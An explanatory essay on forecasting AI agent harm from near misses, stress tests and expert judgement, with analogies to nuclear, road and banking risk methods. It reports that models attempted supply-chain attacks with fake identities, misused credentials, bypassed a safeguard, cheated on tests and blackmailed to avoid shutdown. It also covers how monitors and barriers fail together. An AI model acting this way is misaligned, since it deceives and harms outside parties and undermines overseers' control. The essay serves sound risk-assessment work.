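An obvious way to estimate an accident rate from precursors is to add up their scores and divide by the exposure. The first NRC report used a similar method in 1982. According to Sattison, analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

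Critics object that such sums count the same danger more than once. The invented agent shows how. Suppose an analyst scores each attempt as the NRC would, treating every barrier that failed as failed:

| How far the attempt got | Events per million tasks | Score of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The permission check stopped it | 3,600 | 0.001 | 3.6 |
| The monitor stopped it | 320 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
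| It became a breach without harm | 76 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| It caused harm | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The scores add up to 14.6, but the true number of harmful events is 4. Each row is roughly a complete estimate of the same four harms, so adding the rows counts them almost four times. The analyst can avoid this by giving each of the 4,000 attempts the score it had at the outset, 0.001, which makes the total 4.

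Wheatley and colleagues use a formula of this second kind, and they criticise the NRC for giving Three Mile Island a score of 1. The relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, and the core might then have survived. Their rule is that an outcome, harmful or not, shouldn't be treated as inevitable just because it happened.

It is unclear how much the double counting distorts real estimates. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a Los Alamos paper, compared the simple sum with three other methods on precursors from 1990 to 1993. Theory suggests that the sum is too high, but nobody knows the true accident rate, so the paper could compare the methods only with each other. To limit double counting, the NRC uses the higher of the two possible scores, instead of adding them, when a shutdown coincides with broken equipment. Its analysts also have to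 check that they don't count planned maintenance twice, since the models already allow for it.

An error of a factor of two or four may be tolerable when the alternative is to count accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That count is disputable because it includes Chernobyl and treats Fukushima as three accidents.

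A more difficult problem is that an event tree includes only the paths someone has thought of. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had missed 30% of the American precursors from 2000 to 2010. For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to score or knew too little about.

Sattison and Wheatley's team also disagree about trends. Sattison thinks it would be wrong to infer an overall trend from the programme's reports, because the selection criteria and models kept changing. Wheatley's team nevertheless infers a hundredfold fall in the estimated American accident rate after Three Mile Island. In 1987 the programme began excluding events below 1 in a million, but this can't explain much of the fall, since such events add almost nothing to the sum. Changes to the models could explain more, but nobody can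 tell how much without rescoring the old events.

### Barriers that fail together

The figure of 4 per million depends on the two barriers failing independently. Suppose instead that both read their rules from one configuration file, and that the file is wrong or missing in 0.05 of attempts. Both barriers then fail together. In the other 0.95 of attempts they fail independently, as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.069

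The probability that both barriers fail has risen from 0.02 to 0.069, and the forecast rises from 4 to 13.8, or about 14 harmful events per million tasks. (That this is close to the 14.6 above is a coincidence.)

A company can miss this even if it measures each barrier accurately. Suppose the failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2 already include the cases in which the file is wrong. The forecast is still about 12 per million, three times what the company would get by multiplying the two rates.

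The shared fault also changes which repairs are worth making. Making the permission check ten times as reliable would cut the forecast from 4 to 0.4 if the check and the monitor failed independently. With the shared fault, the forecast would fall only from about 14 to 10, because most of the remaining harm comes through the file. Giving the monitor its own copy of the rules would lower the forecast far more.

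Nuclear engineers know well that a single fault can disable several safety systems. At Davis-Besse, the emergency cooling system and the sprays that cool the containment building were separate, but both drew their water from the same sump, so one blockage would have disabled both. The risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 350 groups of parts that could fail from a common cause, according to Wheatley and colleagues.

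A company can use its own logs to look for a shared fault by measuring how often the second barrier misses attempts that have already passed the first. In the example, the monitor would miss 24% of all attempts if it saw them all, but it misses 48% of those that the permission check let through. If the company tested the monitor only on a separate set of examples, the measured miss rate would be about half the rate for attempts that get past the permission check.

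### What relabelling does to the estimate

The last number in the tree, the probability that a breach causes harm, is usually estimated from the fewest events. Suppose the 0.05 comes from 20 breaches, one that caused serious harm and 19 near misses. A reviewer then finds that four of the near misses interrupted somebody's work for a few minutes, and relabels them as minor incidents. Now 5 of the 20 breaches count as harmful, so the probability becomes 0.25 and the forecast rises from 4 to 20 harmful events per million tasks, although neither the agent nor its barriers have changed.

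The reviewer may well be right, because a short interruption is a harm. The mistake would be to read the 20 as if all of them were like the original 4. The 16 added harms are minor, so the company should calculate each level of severity separately:

| Severity | Breaches out of 20 | Forecast per million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm | 1 | 4 |
| Minor harm | 4 | 16 |
| No harm | 15 | 60 |

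If a serious harm costs €1 million and a minor one costs €50, the expected cost is about €4 million per million tasks, of which the minor harms contribute only €800. A manager who multiplied all 20 harms by €1 million would expect a cost of €20 million. If the relabelling happened between two versions of the agent, the manager might also conclude that the new version is five times as dangerous as the old one.

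Separate severity levels also reduce the effect of disagreement between reviewers, who tend to disagree most about mild harm. The figure for serious harm should vary less between reviewers, but it rests on a single case. One serious harm in 20 breaches is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.1% to 25%. Even with perfect labels, the forecast of 4 per million could therefore be as low as 0.1 or as high as 20.

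### Do near misses predict severe accidents?

Some safety managers skip the event tree and use a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published the best-known one in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury.

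The answer from such a ratio depends heavily on what counts as a near miss. If the company in the invented agent example counts all 3,996 attempts that did no harm, Heinrich's ratio predicts 13 serious harms per million tasks. If it counts only the 76 harmless breaches, the ratio predicts 0.25 per million. The event tree gives 4 per million.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, set out the main criticisms of Heinrich's ratio in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records no longer seem to exist, so nobody can check the ratio, and the wording around it changed between editions of his book. Manuele also disputes many managers' conclusion that reducing minor accidents will reduce severe ones in proportion. He cites American insurance figures for injuries that kept people off work, which show that the frequency of claims under $2,000 fell by 34% between 1999 and 2003, while that of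 claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. He thinks that many severe injuries have different causes from minor ones and often happen during unusual, non-routine work.

These figures are strong evidence against a fixed ratio, but they don't show that near misses are useless. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, point out that people often confuse the claim that near misses and accidents occur in a constant ratio with the claim that they have the same causes. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Falls from a roof and falls on a wet floor might each have the same causes whether or not anyone is hurt, yet a much larger share of the roof falls will kill someone.

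Wright and van der Schaaf tested the second claim on British railway reports, which they sorted into near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the three groups. This supports the claim for railways, although a small sample can miss real differences.

There is similar evidence from driving. *Near crashes as crash surrogate for naturalistic driving studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used recordings from about 100 cars whose drivers had 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. It found no evidence that the two had different causes, and how often drivers had near-crashes was strongly related to how often they crashed. However, near-crashes gave biased estimates of how much particular factors raised the risk. Near-crashes may therefore be better for comparing drivers than for measuring how dangerous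 a habit is.

A low rate of small events is weak evidence that a large one is unlikely if the two have different causes, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005 workers overfilled a tower during a restart, and flammable liquid and vapour escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. That rate mainly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower.

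The Board also found relevant near misses at Texas City. The same kind of vent system in the unit had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. Unlike sprained ankles, these releases were precursors of an explosion. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated a drop in accidental deletions as evidence that its agents had become less likely to break into other organisations.

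### Forecasting crashes from close calls

Road engineers have had some success in forecasting crashes from near misses alone. They film a junction and measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another car on a crossing path reaching it. A gap of two seconds is harmless, half a second is a close call, and zero is a crash. They then use extreme-value theory, the mathematics behind the tail forecasts for language models, to extend the pattern of the shortest gaps down to zero.

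Suppose a camera records the following gaps at an invented junction:

| Gap shorter than | Events per day | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 200 | Measured |
| 0.75 seconds | 20 | Measured |
| 0.5 seconds | 2 | Measured |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.2 | Forecast |
| 0 (a crash) | 0.02, or about 7 a year | Forecast |

The number falls tenfold with each quarter of a second. A week of film would show the pattern in the first three rows but would have only about a 13% chance of including a crash. The forecast depends heavily on how fast the number falls. If it fell tenfold with each fifth of a second, the same 200 gaps a day would mean less than one crash a year.

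Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested a method of this kind in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*. They forecast right-angle crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights and compared the forecasts with crash records that they had not used to fit the model. At 7 of the 12, the forecast fell within the range that the records supported. That is a fair result for a method that needs no crash data, but it isn't reliable enough to trust at a single junction. They said the method's main limitation was the large uncertainty of its estimates, which longer observation would reduce.

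Much of what makes this possible at a road junction is missing for agents. A junction has hundreds of close calls a day and a crash record to check the forecast against. The gap in seconds between two cars also measures closeness on a continuous scale, and the same cars would have collided if one had arrived slightly earlier. Nobody has an equivalent scale for an agent that tries to leave its test environment. Counting the remaining barriers is too coarse, and the last barrier may work quite differently from the ones before it. One candidate is the time between a monitor stopping an agent and the moment its action would have become irreversible, but a developer would first have to show that harm is more frequent when these times are shorter.

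### What an AI developer would have to record

To build the event tree for a real agent, a developer would need at least the following:

- the number of tasks, by type of task and version of the model
- every attempt to exceed a limit, including the ones that a barrier stopped
- the barriers that each attempt met, in order, and whether each one worked
- anything that the barriers have in common, such as an account, a configuration file or an underlying model
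- the outcome of each breach, with its severity and the date of the latest review

Attempts that nobody noticed are the hardest of these to collect. The developer can't tell from a monitor's log how often the monitor misses something, so it would also have to check a random sample of tasks that raised no alarm. If 1 unnoticed breach turns up in 10,000 sampled tasks, the estimate is 100 in a million, more than the 80 assumed in the example above.

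Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, already recommend that developers keep some of this information, in the form of activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make it available to investigators. They mainly want to explain why a particular incident happened. These records would help an analyst draw the branches of a tree, but the analyst would also need the number of ordinary tasks to estimate each branch's probability.

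Nuclear regulators can get such data because the law requires it. Sattison explains that plants must report every failure of a safety function in a standard format, and that the NRC has inspectors permanently on site who would notice a missing report. AI developers rarely publish blocked attempts.

No AI developer appears to have published a full precursor estimate for its agents. Bouke's model comes closest, but none of the published safety evaluations he examined included enough data to use it. Even with that data, the model would cover events only up to the breach, and someone would still have to find out how often a breach does damage outside the laboratory.

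The British tests of July 2026 illustrate why that last branch matters. None of the 10 runs with unauthorised actions led to known harm, but the probability that such a run causes harm could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the share of runs with unauthorised actions (10 of 122) gives about 2% per run, only slightly below the 2.4% upper bound from all 122 runs. Splitting the path into steps therefore adds little unless someone can measure the later steps separately, for example by running a monitor on several hundred recorded attempts and counting how many it catches.

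## What can scenarios and stress tests of agents tell us?

A developer can measure some of the steps between a mistake and a harm without waiting for incidents, by running a stress test that creates dangerous conditions on purpose. The test estimates how likely a behaviour is under those conditions. In simulated runs by AISI, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in other people's software in 29.2% of runs. Its rate of harm in ordinary use could be many thousands of times lower. To estimate that rate, an analyst also has to know how often such conditions arise, whether the barriers hold and what damage follows. One way to fill these gaps is scenario analysis, in which people describe specific ways harm could happen, then judge how likely and how severe each one is.

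### How banks used the two methods

Basel II, a 2004 agreement among banking supervisors from several countries, made banks hold capital against operational risk. This is the risk of losing money through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events such as fraud. Large banks could calculate the required capital with their own models, which had to combine the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, scenario analysis and an assessment of the bank's business and controls.

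Near misses were useful mainly for building the scenarios. Suppose a clerk types three extra zeros and sends €200 million instead of €200,000, and the recipient returns the money the same day. The bank loses nothing, but its managers consider what could have happened. Their records show two such errors a year, and they judge that 1 recipient in 50 would be unable or unwilling to pay the money back. That gives a loss of €200 million about every 25 years, or €8 million a year on average. If they had chosen 1 in 500 instead, the average would have been €800,000 a year, and they could not have told from any record which figure was right.

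The models also had to estimate a yearly loss so large that the bank would exceed it only once in a thousand years. The rules required at least five years of the bank's own data, so the estimate depended heavily on scenarios and on the shape of the curve the bank chose. In 2017 the supervisors decided to abolish the models because they considered them too complex and the methods too varied for one bank's figure to be compared easily with another's. The replacement formula uses figures from a bank's accounts and, in countries that choose to include them, its losses over the previous ten years. It does not use near misses or scenarios.

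Banks still use scenarios to look for weaknesses, but the supervisors no longer let each bank use them to calculate its own capital requirement. A developer whose release date depended on its own estimate of harm would have a similar reason to prefer a low estimate.

Supervisors' stress tests avoid this problem because nobody assigns a probability to the scenario. In 2024 the US Federal Reserve calculated what would happen to 31 large banks if unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 36%. The banks would lose a total of about $685 billion, but all would stay above their minimum capital requirements. The Federal Reserve does not present the scenario as a forecast and doesn't need one, because banks must be able to survive such a recession however unlikely it is.

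A stress test based on a mild scenario can be falsely reassuring. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, and the two largest Irish banks passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

An AI company could set a similar standard for its barriers, such as a rule that the permission system must stop an agent that tries to escape in every run. The company can test whether the system meets this standard without knowing how often agents try to escape in practice. But an insurer needs to know that frequency to set a price, and a company needs it to decide which of two dangers to spend money on.

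### From a test result to a probability of harm

If a company gives its agent 200 tasks that the agent cannot complete, each with an open route to the internet, and the agent attacks an outside system in 40 of them, the attack rate under test conditions is 20%. The 90% interval is about 15% to 25% if the runs are independent. The company has to find three more numbers elsewhere.

| Quantity | Low | High | Where the number could come from |
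| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent attacks, given the test conditions | 15% | 25% | The stress test |
| A real task has those conditions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Logs of real use |
| The barriers fail to stop an attack | 1% | 10% | Tests of the barriers |
| An attack that gets through does serious harm | 5% | 25% | Incidents elsewhere, or experts |

Multiplying the values in each column, as in an event tree, gives between 0.0075 and 6.25 serious harms per million tasks. The high figure is more than 800 times the low one, and the stress test contributes less than a factor of two to that ratio.

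Both ends are unlikely, since all four quantities would have to be extreme in the same direction. The 90% range for the result narrows to about 0.03 to 1.4 harms per million tasks if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and the analyst assumes each quantity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But the errors could easily be related, because the unfinishable tasks that provoke the most attacks may also provoke the most ingenious ones, which are harder to stop. In that case, the company would be wise to keep the wider range.

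More test runs would hardly help. With 800 runs instead of 200, the high figure would still be more than 600 times the low one. If the company instead searched its logs and estimated the frequency of the conditions to within a factor of two, the ratio would drop to about 170.

### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes how AISI obtained its figure. The testers had a language model write 100 scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a hard cybersecurity challenge, its earlier attempts have failed and it appears to have internet access. They ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run, for up to 500 runs per model. Other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the replies of every computer and person the agent contacted, so nothing it did could reach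 the real world. The testers also switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse.

They then recorded how far each run got. In a typical severe case, the agent noticed that the target used a piece of open-source software, studied its maintainer, and wrote and tested malicious code. It then created an account under a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code. Astra reached the last stage, attempting to deliver the malicious code, in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never reached it, but faced only some of the scenarios.

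Even in the simulation, the 29.2% is a rate of attempts rather than successful attacks, because it includes runs in which the simulated maintainer refused the code. But it may also be too low. Some runs ended while the agent was still struggling to get an email address or solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and Souly and colleagues think the agent might have gone further with more time.

The wording of the task made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the testers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it tried in 4 of 49 (8%). That rate is still worrying, and even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. A company would need to know how its own staff write instructions before it could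 judge which of the two results better applied to it.

The test also had no person who could refuse the agent's requests, a barrier that some companies have. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but the test doesn't show how many.

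### Opposite rankings of the same two models

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and reports that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a software security company, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. The rates are about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 740, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

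The two results are compatible because the tests had different conditions. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. Which model misbehaves more overall depends on how common the second situation is. If we pretend that a flag and an attempted attack are equally bad, Astra is worse overall when more than about 1 in 320 tasks have conditions like AISI's. An ordinary software company would probably be well below that share, while a company that uses agents to look for security flaws could be above it.

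A model's rate of misbehaviour also depends on the kind of misbehaviour, so an analyst can't apply a single rate across different tests. In one flagged coding task, Astra used a service's login credential to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard. Socket notes that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer flags in total. GPT-5.5 never attempted a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation, yet it cheated in 11.4% of runs in a separate AISI study of hacking tasks with set rules, as The Decoder reports. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, or 67 of 475.

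Other tests measure what an agent can do when told to attack. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for intruders. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while Sol never did. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78% at 95% confidence. Because the agents were told to attack, this evidence belongs in the third row of the table above, which concerns barriers, and doesn't show how often they would attack without being asked.

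Even as a measure of barriers, the 78% applies only to that network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some ways it differed from a real company's: no security team was watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the network also had none of the neglected old systems that many companies run, and the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

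### When a model recognises the test

A rate measured in tests can mislead if the model behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. The obvious worry is that models behave better when observed, and an early example is consistent with this. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), which is summarized in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), studied 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

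Anthropic built the scenario so that the agent had few other ways to avoid being shut down, and said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. In a further experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

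The 2026 tests point in the other direction. Astra sometimes said it attacked outsiders because the setting was simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of the case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 but still at rates Anthropic found concerning, and they did so only after stating that their environment was simulated.

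These models may still act harmfully in the real world, because they may mistake it for a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as one. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 20% of the runs in which it believes its surroundings are simulated, and never otherwise. If it mistakes 5% of comparable real tasks for simulations, it will act harmfully in 1% of all comparable real tasks.

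A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour either. Astra once stated that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. It often described the same target as real and as simulated at different points in a single run, and it attacked some targets after calling them probably real. Souly and colleagues do not rule out that the model was justifying an attack it would have made anyway.

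Testers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model recognises the test, because the remaining runs would not be a fair sample. The most extreme scenarios are presumably the easiest to recognise. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the evaluators Apollo Research found signs of recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Even when Astra did mention it, AISI's tools at first missed some of the statements because Astra's reasoning read so differently from that of earlier models.

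A better experiment would vary only the realism. Testers could run the same task in a crude simulation, a careful one and a sealed copy of a real system, then compare the rates of attack. If the rate stays about the same, recognising the test probably has little effect on that behaviour. If it halves at each step towards realism, the careful simulation probably overstates the rate in real use.

### Do test rates match rates in use?

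Astra's 29.2% has no comparable deployment figure, because the public version comes with the filters that AISI had switched off. The closest real case is the British test of July 2026, in which AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. This 8.2% rate is close to Sol's 6.3% in the later simulation, but the similarity means little because most of the July actions came from Mythos 5 rather than Sol, and AISI counted any unauthorised action against outsiders, not only attempts to deliver malicious code.

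OpenAI warns against treating several of its own scores as real-world frequencies. It built one set of tests around difficult conversations in which earlier models had not yet given ideal answers, and it says the error rates do not represent average use. It added in a later correction to the system card that an absence of failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks is more promising as a forecast because it starts from real work that OpenAI's staff give to agents. A company could check such a simulation by comparing its flags with what monitors find in real use of the same model. If the simulation produces 3 flags per 10,000 tasks and the monitors find 1, the company could divide later simulated rates by three. But it could do so only for misbehaviour common enough to count in both places. An attack that happens once in ten million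 tasks would appear in neither, and the company would have no reason to assume that the same correction applied.

### Why test such unlikely conditions?

Extreme tests find failures in few runs. If a situation arises in 1 in 3,000 tasks and leads to an attempted attack 29.2% of the time, a tester sampling ordinary tasks at random would need about 31,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt. A tester who created the situation deliberately would need nine runs for the same chance. The developer can then study the transcript, change the instructions or add a barrier without knowing how common the situation is.

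The tests also turn up variations on the original incident. In AISI's simulation, Astra used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified its code as malicious. A maintainer who knows about this trick can give less weight to comments from new accounts.

Comparisons between models are usually more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Astra and Sol were tested under the same artificial conditions, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is some evidence of a real change in behaviour. That evidence is weaker because Astra commented on the simulation more often than Sol did, and Souly and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase this explains. A comparison is also unfair if the testers choose scenarios that one of the models has already failed. The ten scenarios behind the figure of 26 in 50 were the ones Astra had failed most often, so they would exaggerate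 its difference from any other model.

The objection to reading such a rate as a forecast is that researchers chose the conditions because they were likely to produce the behaviour. Souly and colleagues, for example, gave the scenario writer guidance on what tends to elicit it. Gentler scenarios would have produced a lower rate, and more runs would not show which set of scenarios better resembles real use. The programmer Willison found the July attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given how AISI had set up the test.

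That objection is weaker when companies create the same conditions themselves. Developers run hard hacking tests on their own models with the filters off, and the Hugging Face breach began in one of these tests. Conditions like AISI's are close to normal for such tests, and the figure in the second row of the table might be nearer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

### Building scenarios from near misses

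A near miss is a good starting point for a scenario because most of the steps leading to harm have already happened. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), the risk analyst Gordon Woo describes how to use near misses to search for downward counterfactuals, which are ways a past event could have turned out worse. People more readily imagine how things could have gone better, so Woo recommends searching systematically, by changing one circumstance at a time and following the consequences.

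Applied to the maintainer who refused the malicious code in July, the search might go like this:

1. The maintainer is busy and accepts the code.
2. The project publishes a new version before anyone else reads it.
3. Other programs install the update automatically.
4. One of those programs runs in a hospital, and the code shuts it down.

Each step is possible, but every added step makes the whole story less likely. An analyst who found the fourth version vivid could easily overestimate its probability. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the hospital would lose its program in 1 of 10,000 such attempts. The analyst still has to estimate the actual probabilities, because the search only produces the steps.

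AISI also based its simulation on real events, but varied the task rather than the ending. It drew on the July incident and similar cases, and began most runs with a summary of the agent's earlier failed work, because such summaries had played a part in July. One near miss led to 100 situations in which testers could measure a rate. The weakness of this approach is that it looks for failures similar to known ones. AISI describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and open problem.

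A reverse stress test helps with this because it starts from the bad outcome. British financial regulators have long required banks to imagine that their business has failed and work backwards to what could have caused it. The invented company could start from the permanent loss of its customer database. For that to happen, something must delete the live copy, every backup must be missing or useless, and nobody must notice in time. An engineer checking these conditions might discover that one account can delete both the database and the off-site backup. The company could fix that quickly, without deciding whether an agent, a thief or an administrator was most likely to misuse it.

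### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When neither logs nor tests can be used to estimate a probability, assessors usually rely on expert judgement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured way to collect it, based on methods from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can reach, and trace how each could lead to harm to society. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the entries into a report card.

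They prefer probability bands, for instance one power of ten wide, to single figures. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers. A neural network has no comparable parts, its developer keeps retraining it, and it may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. Readers can also combine bands. Ten separate dangers, each with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, add up to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Verbal estimates can't be added this way. For example, Anthropic describes the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", which one reader could take to mean 1 in 200 and another 1 in a million.

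*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the French research organisation SaferAI, goes further towards numerical estimates of risk. It presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each split into steps. Experts, and language models simulating experts, used AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much such systems would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Repeated random draws from these estimates gave a range for the total risk. The models concern criminals rather than agents that exceed their limits, but a developer could use the same structure for the rows of the table above. The developer would still have to rely on judgement to link test scores to real attacks.

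Some experts judge better than others, and the mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to find out which. Before the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows. For every quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores experts on how often their ranges contain the truth and how narrow those ranges are, and gives more weight to those who do well on both. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about twice. An expert whose ranges miss eight times is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss eight or more only about 4 times in 10,000.

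A company could take its calibration questions from its own records, for example by asking what share of test attacks a monitor missed last quarter. Someone who answers these well may not be able to judge the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen. The method works best when the calibration questions closely resemble the real ones, but for the worst outcomes there are no known answers from which to write such questions.

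Experts can disagree widely about such outcomes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI risk gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%, about one-eighth as high. The two groups discussed their forecasts for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

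With a spread like that, the answer can depend on how the estimates are averaged. Say three experts put the chance that a task has dangerous conditions at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 300 and comes almost entirely from the first expert's estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents when the estimates are written as powers of ten, is about 1 in 4,600. The two averages differ by a factor of more than 15, so a company should publish the individual estimates as well as whichever average it uses.

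Close knowledge of a system does not guarantee a good forecast either. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. One failed prediction is not enough to judge AISI's forecasters, but a dozen such questions, with answers due within a year, would make a reasonable calibration set for anyone who forecasts what agents will be able to do.
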